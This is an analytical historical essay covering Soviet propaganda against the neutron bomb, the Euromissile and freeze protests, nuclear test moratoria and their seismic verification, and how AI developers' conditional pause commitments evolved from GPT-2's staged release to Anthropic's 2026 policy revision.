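The CIA's *Meeting with HPSCI Staffer Loch Johnson, 16 February 1978* (1978), a set of papers prepared for Congress, includes a study of the Soviet campaign against the neutron bomb that CIA analysts finished on 2 September 1977. The agency had asked its stations abroad to look for four Soviet propaganda themes, including the neutron bomb and American support for Israel. The replies were so overwhelmingly about the neutron bomb that the analysts dropped the other three themes. The analysts also had weekly counts of Soviet press and radio commentary. In the week of 4–10 July, an insignificant number of the more than 3,000 items concerned the neutron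 bomb. From 25 July to 14 August, it received more attention than any other subject.

These figures are good evidence that Moscow ran a large, coordinated campaign. The analysts also concluded that the campaign had stimulated criticism in the West, which is much harder to establish. They accepted that some editors sincerely disliked the weapon, but did not estimate how much criticism Western newspapers would have printed without the campaign. When one source told them that such themes would appear in local media "totally independent of Soviet influence", they took the remark as a sign of how well the propaganda had worked, but by that reasoning any criticism of the weapon would prove Soviet success.

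The study cannot show what influenced Carter, because the analysts finished it seven months before he made his decision. They also gave no estimate of what the campaign cost. The agency had its own reasons for circulating the study in early 1978, when a House subcommittee was looking into the agency's relations with journalists. An official recommended sending it because "it helps our cause to demonstrate the media capability of the Soviets".

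The State Department's analysts disagreed with the CIA about how the controversy began. They thought the Soviet Union had started its mass campaign only after seeing a strong reaction in Western Europe. Egon Bahr, a senior figure in Chancellor Schmidt's party, denounced the weapon in the party weekly on 21 July 1977, and the three weeks of heaviest Soviet commentary began four days later. The dates are inconclusive, because some Soviet-controlled organisations had started protesting on 19 July. But the Post had published its first article six weeks before that, so Moscow at most enlarged a dispute that Americans had begun.

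### Where the 100 million dollars came from

Writers still often repeat that the Soviet Union spent $100 million on the campaign. The figure seems to have entered public debate in August 1981, when Reagan told reporters that the Soviet Union had spent about that much "in Western Europe alone a few years ago". William Casey, Reagan's CIA director, repeated it in a 1984 speech. Neither man explained how it was calculated.

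The State Department partly explained the estimate within days of Reagan's remark. According to *Weapon questioned*, a report by the New Zealand news agency NZPA on 19 August 1981, it covered subsidies to West European communist parties and front groups, advertisements, and travel by Soviet lobbyists and Western visitors to Moscow. The report gives the total as more than $120 million, probably because NZPA converted it into New Zealand dollars.

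Moscow had been subsidising West European communists for decades. If officials counted those regular payments in their $100 million figure, it includes a lot of money that Moscow would have spent even without a neutron bomb to campaign against. A former Soviet diplomat whom Ferran interviewed also doubted the figure, because he thought Soviet influence work at the time was more general. The figure is best treated as an undocumented official claim, and even an accurate total would not show what the money achieved.

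### How much the campaign moved Carter

According to Ferran, Robert Gates, who worked on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, wrote that Carter thought no ally wanted the weapon on its soil and saw it as a political liability. Gates added that Soviet propaganda had probably shaped this view "to some extent". A Hungarian Communist Party official called the campaign one of the most significant and successful since the Second World War, but he had an obvious interest in saying so.

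Carter's fear of escalation, which Viola emphasises, may have owed little to Soviet propaganda. Western and Soviet critics had both been warning of escalation since the previous summer, but Carter had trained as a nuclear engineer in the navy and could have recognised the danger himself.

Comparisons with other weapons are better evidence than the testimony. In 1977 and 1978 Soviet strategists were probably much more worried about long-range American cruise missiles than about the neutron bomb. Soviet writers kept mentioning the two together, in the same outlets and the same months, but the Western public took little interest in cruise missiles. Soviet propagandists could evidently enlarge an existing controversy but not start one at will.

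Moscow campaigned against the neutron bomb again when Reagan ordered its production in August 1981. *Soviet Propaganda Alert No. 1* (1981), published by the US government's overseas information agency, USICA, ranked this campaign among the biggest Soviet propaganda efforts in recent memory. The propagandists first warned that an army could use the weapon to clear a path for its own troops. They later stressed how long the radiation would last, and had to play down the earlier warning because troops could not quickly cross contaminated ground.

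Carter had made his decision depend on allied governments, which protesters could pressure. Reagan had never shared Carter's doubts and did not change his mind. He kept the warheads in the United States, so protesters had no allied government to press for a refusal.

### The Euromissiles

On 12 December 1979 NATO decided to counter the Soviet SS-20 by putting 572 new American missiles (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles) in five West European countries, starting in late 1983. It also offered the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. As in the abandoned plan for the neutron bomb, NATO would deploy the missiles unless the Soviet Union first made a good enough concession. NATO gave up little by waiting four years, since the missiles were not yet ready.

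The protests against the missiles were among the largest in West European history. About 300,000 people gathered in Bonn in October 1981 and about 400,000 in Amsterdam the following month. More than half a million protested in The Hague in October 1983. But voters in the two most important host countries chose governments that supported deployment, in West Germany in March 1983 and in Britain that June. The West German parliament approved the missiles by 286 votes to 226 on 22 November. The first Pershing IIs began arriving the next day, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

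Protest did win one deferral. In June 1984 the Dutch government postponed its decision on 48 cruise missiles, saying it would accept them if the Soviet Union had more than 378 SS-20s deployed on 1 November 1985. This condition was far clearer than the one Carter had set for the neutron bomb, and American satellites could check it. On that date NATO counted 441. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had said a month earlier that only 243 were on alert facing Europe, but the Dutch condition covered the whole Soviet Union. The government agreed to take the missiles, despite a petition against them with more than 3.5 million signatures. The missiles never arrived, because the United States and the Soviet Union first signed a treaty banning them.

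### The freeze

American protesters wanted something broader. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them, with each side able to verify that the other had stopped. Up to a million people demonstrated in New York on 12 June 1982, and that autumn voters backed a freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot.

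Reagan objected that a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages. This objection was serious in Europe, where the Soviet Union had deployed hundreds of SS-20s and NATO had not yet deployed any of its new missiles. Supporters of the freeze answered that both sides had far more warheads than they needed to deter an attack, so the difference did not matter much.

The House of Representatives narrowly rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982, by 204 votes to 202, and passed an amended one in May 1983, by 278 to 149. The resolution would not have bound Reagan, and the Senate rejected a freeze that October. Three weeks after passing the resolution, the House released money for the MX, a new long-range missile with ten warheads. Many members apparently satisfied voters who wanted a freeze while still funding the weapons it would have stopped.

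### The charge that Moscow ran the movement

In late 1982 Reagan said that foreign agents had helped instigate the freeze movement. The White House named a Reader's Digest article by the journalist John Barron as one of his sources. *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'* (Barron, 1982) described the nuclear freeze as a campaign by the KGB, the Soviet security service, and drew on the account of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB officer who had defected. It also said that most supporters were patriotic and sensible. That autumn Senator Jeremiah Denton cited Barron's work to explain why he had delayed a measure for a National Peace Day, according to papers in the Reagan Library.

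Barron made a strong case that Moscow controlled the World Peace Council, pointing out that the council had never criticised a Soviet weapon and had endorsed the invasion of Afghanistan. He had much less evidence that the council or the KGB controlled the freeze campaign, whose main proposal came from Forsberg. Even *Moscow and the Peace Offensive* concedes that the campaign's roots were American.

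FBI officials told the House Intelligence Committee that Soviet agents were trying to influence the nuclear freeze movement but did not control or dominate it. In December 1982 the committee's chairman, Edward Boland, said its hearings had produced no evidence that Moscow directed the movement.

The investigators were looking mainly at the United States, and Soviet influence was stronger in parts of Western Europe. In 1981 Denmark expelled a Soviet diplomat after he offered to pay for newspaper advertisements against nuclear weapons. After 1989, East German files showed that the country's secret police had supported Generals for Peace, a group of retired NATO officers who opposed the missiles. But State Department analysts had concluded by September 1981 that the West European peace movement had "a life of its own", even though Moscow had open and secret ties to it. Soviet officials did not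 act as if they controlled all of it. In late 1982 the head of the Soviet Peace Committee publicly attacked European Nuclear Disarmament, a network that opposed Soviet missiles as well as American ones.

### What produced the 1987 treaty

In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the new missiles if the Soviet Union gave up its SS-20s and older missiles of similar range. This "zero option" became the basis of the treaty that he and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987. It required the two countries to destroy 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

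In *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), the historian Lawrence Wittner gives protesters much of the credit. West German Social Democrats and peace campaigners had called for a zero solution before Reagan did, and his officials adopted the idea partly to calm European opinion. Wittner also stresses that Gorbachev met Western antinuclear campaigners and took up some of their ideas.

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf makes a narrower claim in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), that the freeze movement helped push Reagan into opening talks on long-range missiles in 1982. He reached this conclusion by checking whether protest came before changes in American policy and whether officials had been responding to it. Activists can make leaders fear for the next election, strengthen sympathetic members of Congress, or give useful arguments to officials who already favour talks.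 Their effect on the opening of talks is easier to show than an effect on the final treaty, because a president can open talks by himself.

Reagan's supporters credit the treaty to the deployment rather than the protests. Soviet leaders refused the zero option while they could still hope protesters would stop the missiles without any Soviet concession, and accepted it only after the missiles had arrived. In his memoirs Gorbachev likened the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes, to a pistol held to his country's head. On this view, the protests may have delayed the treaty by giving Moscow a reason to wait.

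But Konstantin Chernenko, who led the Soviet Union before Gorbachev, faced the same missiles and made no such concession, so the treaty probably also depended on having a Soviet leader who wanted to stop competing. Protest best explains why Gorbachev had such a sweeping offer to accept. Without the deployment, though, he would have had much less to gain by accepting it.

### Open and closed societies

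In his 1984 speech, quoted in Code and Dagger's *Traitors Are Bad, Propaganda Is Worse*, Casey complained of Soviet "assaults" on "public opinion in free countries". The United States could not respond in the same way. When a few Muscovites founded an independent peace group in June 1982, the authorities harassed them and confined one of the founders to a psychiatric hospital. No Soviet newspaper could have revealed a secret warhead in the budget, as Pincus did. A closed society can therefore press an open one to hold back, while its own government faces little similar pressure.

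An open society also supplies much of its rival's propaganda material. USICA noted that Soviet propagandists liked to quote Western newspapers and experts because they thought even Soviet citizens found these sources more believable than Soviet ones. Carter's inaugural promise to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons was also useful to them.

The imbalance is real, but it does not always favour restraint. People in open societies can also campaign for weapons, as the neutron bomb's supporters in Congress did, and public argument can expose a bad plan before a government has spent much on it. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-20 without public debate, and Gorbachev later considered the deployment a serious mistake.

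Foreign support does not make an argument false. Peter Hill-Norton, a former head of Britain's armed forces, opposed the neutron bomb on strategic grounds, and Pravda's agreement did not weaken his reasons. Nor does a movement become foreign because a foreign government helps pay for some of its advertisements. But foreign money can change which arguments people hear most often. The groups that Moscow paid said a great deal about American missiles and almost nothing about the SS-20, so West Europeans had good reason to ask who was paying them.

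## Nuclear test moratoria since 1985 and how they are monitored

Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him in an effort to end testing. President Reagan refused, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Both countries stopped in the early 1990s, and by late November 2026 neither the United States nor Russia had openly tested again. This halt has lasted even though the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would make it permanent, has never entered into force.

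### The moratorium that Reagan refused to join

Gorbachev first announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests until the end of 1985, then extended it to 31 March 1986. He also offered to continue the halt until the next American test. The United States tested on 22 March, but Moscow said it would continue the halt through the end of the month anyway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). When the United States tested again in April, the Soviet government declared itself free to resume. After the Chernobyl reactor accident, Gorbachev extended the halt to August and later to 1 January 1987.

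These extensions weakened Gorbachev's bargaining position because they showed Washington that it could keep testing and still benefit from the Soviet halt. But he was also addressing other audiences. FBIS (1986), a US government service that analysed foreign broadcasts, thought he had aimed his August speech mainly at Western critics of Reagan's policy. Its analysts also noted that he worked hard to justify the halt to Soviet viewers, and suspected that he faced pressure at home to resume testing.

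The Reagan administration said that it could not verify a halt and that it needed tests to be sure its weapons worked. It also wanted tests for its planned space-based missile defence, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* reported. American laboratories were then working on a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which they could not develop without nuclear tests.

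By December 1986 Soviet officials wanted to resume nuclear testing without losing the political credit they had earned by stopping. In a secret memorandum, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (Wilson Center, 1986), they counted 23 American tests since the halt began and warned that waiting longer might harm Soviet security. They proposed to resume only after the first American test of 1987, and then test about as often as before. They chose the day of the announcement with the Western press in mind, because it covered world events most fully at the end of the week.

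The United States tested on 3 February 1987. Western diplomats thought Soviet scientists would need only a week to prepare an explosion once ordered, according to Papers Past's *Soviet N-test 'ready in week'*. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February, after nineteen months without a test, and carried out 23 more tests that year. It had evidently kept its test site ready throughout the pause.

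### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Private scientists were able to address the verification objection. In October 1985 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, a close adviser to Gorbachev, told his American colleague Frank von Hippel that foreigners could set up seismometers around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Cochran (2025), who led the American side of the resulting project, calls this an astonishing reversal of Soviet secrecy. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to place three seismic stations near each country's test site.

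Only the American side of the project was private. In July the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee (1986) approved the stations and told its propaganda department to arrange an interview in Pravda and a television report. NRDC also wanted publicity, because it hoped to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban.

*The Soviet–American Project on Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a Russian history, describes how the stations worked. The three stations formed a triangle around the test site, each 200 to 300 kilometres from it. The scientists began with portable instruments and in 1987 lowered more sensitive ones into boreholes about 100 metres deep, where the ground is quieter. They then set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons, and the stations recorded all of them clearly. The scientists concluded that three such stations could detect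 and locate explosions at the site as small as about 10 tons of TNT (0.01 kilotons).

At that sensitivity, the stations could have detected almost any test at Semipalatinsk, but the moratorium ended before the borehole instruments were running. Western seismometers in Norway had been recording explosions at the site since 1968, so the US government hardly needed the new stations to know that ordinary Soviet testing had stopped. The stations also could not show what Soviet weapons laboratories were doing, and they would have been much less useful for detecting a small, muffled explosion thousands of kilometres away.

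Once testing resumed, Soviet officials ordered the Americans to switch off their equipment a few days before each explosion, as an NRDC lawyer explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Atomic Test Expected Soon*. The Soviet government was willing to let foreigners confirm that it was not testing, but not yet to let them measure its tests. In November 1986 the US State Department had also restricted monitoring by refusing to let the Soviet team enter Nevada. The team had to choose sites there from documents, and its stations did not start work until early 1988.

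The project contributed more to a dispute over large tests. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and Reagan's officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. They judged the size of the tests by the strength of the seismic waves, which depends on the rock as well as the bomb. Rock around Semipalatinsk absorbs less of the energy than rock in Nevada. Amramina and Pilipenko report that waves from an explosion there should be more than twice as large as those from an equal explosion in Nevada.

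That makes a big difference to the estimated yield. Seismologists commonly assume that the amplitude A of the waves grows with the yield Y roughly as

A ∝ Y^0.75

so an amplitude twice as large implies a yield 2^(1/0.75), or about 2.5, times as large. An analyst who used a Nevada scale without correcting for the rock would take a legal Soviet explosion of 100 kilotons for an illegal one of about 250.

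Many specialists already knew this. Amramina and Pilipenko, who both worked at the Soviet partner institute, concede that the project taught seismologists little but argue that it mattered because it showed politicians what seismology could do. That seems right. In 1988 the two governments measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and in June 1990 they signed new verification terms for the 150-kiloton limit, including on-site measurements. The private stations were not the only cause, though, because the 1987 missile treaty had already brought American inspectors to Soviet bases.

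In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives scientists such as Velikhov and von Hippel considerable credit for the changes in Soviet policy. They could reach Gorbachev directly, and he could overrule his military. They had no comparable influence over Reagan, whose administration kept testing even as its verification argument grew weaker. This suggests that it mainly wanted the tests themselves.

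### How the present moratorium began

Soviet citizens could also protest by then, and in 1989 a mass movement against nuclear testing formed in Kazakhstan. The Semipalatinsk test site there closed in August 1991, after 456 tests. The Soviet Union had carried out its last explosion in October 1990, at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya.

In the United States, Congress imposed the halt through a law whose main sponsors included Senator Mark Hatfield. The law stopped all tests for nine months from October 1992. It then allowed up to 15 tests, mainly to improve the safety of warheads, and prohibited testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton carried out none of the 15 tests, so the last American test remains the one code-named Divider, on 23 September 1992.

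India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, which appears to have met the law's condition for resuming tests. Since then, the American moratorium has depended mainly on each president's policy and on Congress's reluctance to fund new tests.

France and China last tested nuclear weapons in 1996. That September the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. It can enter into force only after 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear weapons or reactors, ratify it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) counts 179 ratifications, but these do not include nine of the 44. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

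The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and that American warheads would remain reliable without tests. Russia said it withdrew its ratification to put itself on an equal footing with the United States, and that it would continue its moratorium.

A government that tested would still face diplomatic consequences. In 1995, American support for a test ban helped persuade countries without nuclear weapons to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, as the Arms Control Association has pointed out. Those countries could fairly accuse a nuclear power that tested of breaking its side of the bargain.

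### Keeping warheads without exploding them

American officials worried in the late 1950s that a halt to testing would ruin their weapons laboratories. Since the mid-1990s the Stockpile Stewardship Program has given the laboratories other work. Engineers take warheads apart to find and replace ageing parts. Physicists simulate explosions on supercomputers and use a giant laser in California to create some of the conditions inside a warhead. They also squeeze plutonium with chemical explosives in tunnels in Nevada, keeping it "subcritical" so that it cannot sustain a chain reaction.

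This work reduces what a country would gain by breaking a moratorium, because a country that can keep its warheads reliable without testing them has less reason to test. Some doubt remains, because repairs gradually make the warheads different from the versions that scientists tested, and a really new design would be harder to trust.

The United States also has more test data than anyone else. The Hoover Institution counts 1,030 American tests, 715 Soviet and 45 Chinese. Experts told Losey (*Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US*, 2025) that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would probably follow and learn more than it did. American restraint is easier to believe because it serves American interests. That argument is much less reassuring about China, which stopped with far less data and has since been building up its arsenal.

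The American halt would also take a long time to reverse. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) estimates that resuming contained underground tests would take 36 months or more, compared with the week that diplomats estimated for the Soviet Union in 1987. Rivals would probably notice the preparations, but the delay would also prevent the United States from quickly matching a Russian or Chinese test series, a problem it faced in 1961.

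### How monitors tell a bomb from an earthquake

The treaty's monitoring system is already working. In Chernenko's interview *"It Worries Me When States Allow a Return to Nuclear Tests"*, Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organisation, said that more than 90 per cent of its 337 planned stations and laboratories were complete. Russia hosts 32 of them and still sends their data to Vienna, where all 188 signatories can use it. Some stations record seismic waves, others detect sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and the rest collect radioactive particles and gases.

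To tell explosions from earthquakes, seismologists now combine several clues with the direction of the first ground movement, on which the Geneva experts of 1958 mainly relied. One is depth, since many earthquakes start 20 kilometres down, deeper than anyone can bury a bomb. Another is the balance between waves that travel through the Earth and slower waves that travel along its surface. An explosion releases its energy from a small space in a fraction of a second. An earthquake produces stronger surface waves because rock slides along a much larger fault for longer. At closer range, analysts also compare compression waves, which explosions produce efficiently, with the sideways shaking that earthquakes tend to produce.

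An experienced seismologist can sometimes tell an earthquake from an explosion at a glance. Two minutes before one planned explosion in Kazakhstan, the seismic recorder began to move, and many people in the room thought that someone had fired early. A seismologist from the University of California, San Diego, saw at once that it was a distant earthquake, possibly in the western Pacific. The explosion went off on time, and its waves reached the station about 25 seconds later.

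Monitors look for radioactive gases such as xenon to tell whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical, because seismic waves cannot show this. The gases can seep out of the rock and drift for thousands of kilometres. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, yet seismic stations around the world recorded it. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected xenon that matched a release from North Korea. But xenon does not always escape, and factories that make medical isotopes emit it too.

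### Tests too small to identify

Floyd has put the network's detection threshold at roughly 500 tons of TNT. The network can often detect smaller explosions near its stations, but a country could hide a larger one by muffling it. With as much muffling as in the American cavity test of 1966, a 500-ton explosion would look like one of about 7 tons, and in deep salt the cavity would need to be only about 40 metres across. A Soviet test in 1976, in a cavity somewhat too small for full muffling, weakened the signal only about 30 times, which would make a 500-ton explosion look like one of about 17 tons.

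Stations like NRDC's, with a detection threshold of about 10 tons, would miss the first of these explosions but detect the second. Seismometers near a test site therefore make this kind of cheating much riskier, but they cannot rule it out.

In still smaller experiments, scientists can let plutonium go just beyond the subcritical limit inside an underground steel vessel, releasing nuclear energy equal to a few kilograms of TNT or less. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States interprets it as banning any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however brief, and American officials have doubted for years that Russia and China follow the same rule. Distant seismometers cannot show whether they do. Satellite photographs help little, because new tunnels and buildings at a test site could also be used for permitted experiments.

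In February 2026 the State Department official Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of muffling explosions to hide them. China denied it. Floyd said his network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that date. This does not disprove the accusation, because the network's record would look the same if China had successfully hidden a small test.

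On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). The explosion imitated a muffled nuclear test of the kind that American officials accuse China of conducting (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Better seismology may reduce the number of unexplained suspicious events, but inspectors at the site would help more.

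The treaty allows such inspections only after it enters into force. Until then, governments have no legal duty to share data from their monitoring stations either. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, practised an inspection in Namibia, with planted evidence and one team playing the suspected country.

### The dispute over testing since October 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. He did not say whether he meant nuclear explosions. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, noted in a statement for the NTI, which works to reduce nuclear risks, that the Energy Department would normally conduct nuclear explosions and that Russia had recently tested new nuclear delivery systems. The president may therefore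 have been thinking of missiles. On 2 November Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions (Madhani 2025).

Trump nevertheless repeated the idea and accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. President Putin said Russia would test if the United States did, and Russian officials received orders to prepare the Novaya Zemlya site as a precaution, according to Kommersant's *Russian Foreign Ministry Calls Prospects for the Test Ban "Hazy"*. In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said Russia was still observing its moratorium.

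The case for Trump's demand for equality is weaker than it looks, even if the accusations are true. The alleged tests are small, and the Hoover Institution quotes a National Research Council finding that very small tests would add little to what the United States learns from stockpile stewardship. China might gain more from them. A full-scale American test would be far more useful to scientists, but it would give Russia and China a reason to carry out their own.

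As of November 2026, none of the five recognised nuclear powers had carried out a confirmed test since 1996, and the last confirmed test by any country was North Korea's in September 2017, according to Kommersant's *Head of Test Ban Organisation Warns of a "Domino Effect"*. Floyd told the newspaper that if one major power resumed testing, others would very likely follow. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

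## AI developers' promises to pause, 2019 to early 2026

When AI developers began promising to hold back dangerous models, outsiders mostly had to take their word for it, because no instrument shows outsiders what an AI company's computers are training. OpenAI made the first well-known decision to hold back a model in 2019, when it delayed the model's release. From 2023, developers published conditional promises that set out in advance what would make them stop. Anthropic, which had published the first of these, withdrew its general pledge to pause in February 2026.

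### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as producing fake news or spam, and released a much smaller one instead.

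In May OpenAI adopted what it called a "staged release", in which it would publish increasingly large versions and look for signs of misuse between them. The February version was 8 per cent of the size of the full model and the next was about a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review. A version about half the size followed in August. OpenAI let selected research institutions study the full model before releasing it on 5 November, almost nine months after announcing it.

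By August, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article in a newsletter from the education company deeplearning.ai. Some of them also staged their releases, so OpenAI's example may have had some influence. But two graduate students at Brown University put their replica online that month, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

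OpenAI reported in August that it had found no malicious uses of the versions then available, but this does not show that the delay prevented any harm. If GPT-2 had been very useful to propagandists, some of them would probably have used the Brown replica that autumn, and in November OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study the risk, and OpenAI's partners found that the model's output could be as credible as New York Times articles. It was still a weak deferral, because OpenAI put off only the release, decided itself when to end the delay, and could not stop anyone else from building the same thing.

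### How a conditional pause works

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major developer paused. That September Anthropic promised to pause if certain conditions were met. The promise followed an approach that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities, were developing.

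Such a policy, now usually called a safety framework, works in four steps. The developer names a capability that would be dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It chooses tests that should reveal when a model is close to having that capability. It lists the safeguards such a model would need. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer stops.

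In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. It placed its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined the second condition as a 50 per cent success rate on a list of tasks.

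Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". A level 3 model could lead to either halt. Anthropic would not continue training the model until the company's security was good enough to make theft by criminals unlikely, because a thief could use the model without any restrictions. It would not release the model until experts had tried hard to misuse it and found no risk of catastrophe.

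The tests had to give early warning, since a model might become dangerous between one test and the next. Anthropic planned to test each time effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, had grown fourfold. It wanted the tests to give a warning once a model had a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If that level were 600 units, the warning should come from 100 units. A model that passed at 99 units would be tested again at 396, which is still below 600. With a threefold buffer instead of a sixfold one, the warning would come only from 200 units, and a model that passed at 199 could reach 796 before its next test.

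This calculation depends on correctly estimating where the danger begins. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that in one domain it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It dropped the requirement because researchers could not yet predict with confidence how large a buffer they needed.

### What other developers promised

Other companies soon adopted similar policies. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 developers from several countries, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, signed a set of voluntary commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This is the broadest of the promises, because it covers both development and release and makes no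 exception for competition. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the commitments include no inspector or penalty.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two main capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out what those safeguards should be. OpenAI could therefore train a model with High capability and use it internally under security controls while still preparing the safeguards for release.

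The OpenAI framework also lets the company relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

Google DeepMind is less definite about stopping. Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, it planned to put development or deployment on hold, or take other protective steps, if safeguards were not ready in time. Under the February 2025 version, its response "may" involve a hold. It also warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

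These exceptions are understandable, but together they can weaken safeguards at one company after another. If one careless company releases a dangerous model, a second may relax its safeguards in response, and a third can then cite two competitors instead of one to justify doing the same. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this process but doesn't stop it. The Soviet Union used a similar excuse in 1961, when it resumed nuclear testing and cited French tests as a reason.

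### How Anthropic's promise had already changed

Anthropic's first policy contained a much narrower exception, under which the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the company could then lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would have to make a strong case to the US government for regulation.

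Anthropic made two smaller changes as its models approached level 3. In March 2025 it withdrew its original promise to define its tests for level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. On 14 May it narrowed its level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Later that month it applied the level 3 safeguards for the first time.

Anthropic argued that theft by the few employees capable of it did not significantly affect the risk from a model that large numbers of people could use. That argument is reasonable, but the company had relaxed its standard shortly before it had to comply, and outsiders could not tell whether it would have met the older version.

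### The terms of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began by recalling "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not contain this commitment. It instead separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and lists only two situations in which Anthropic must delay development and deployment.

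In the first, Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. But the duty applies only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead and considers a three-month lead too short to be significant. The clause could then require a delay of at most about six months, even if the safety problem took years to solve.

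In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, has contained the risk. Anthropic must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If just one competitor has a useful safeguard that Anthropic lacks, Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort to match it, and only if doing so would cost no more than it cost the competitor.

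"Highly capable" means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Neither duty applies to models below that level, or when a careless competitor is close behind.

Some promises remain unconditional. Anthropic promises to keep its level 3 protections, or better ones, against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It also promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, though it does not treat the goals as hard commitments. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even these promises.

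### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

Anthropic's main reason is that one company cannot control the total risk. If it stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, the most careless developers would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on advanced models. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. In 2023 it had taken a stricter view, writing that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models did not make the same risk acceptable in its own.

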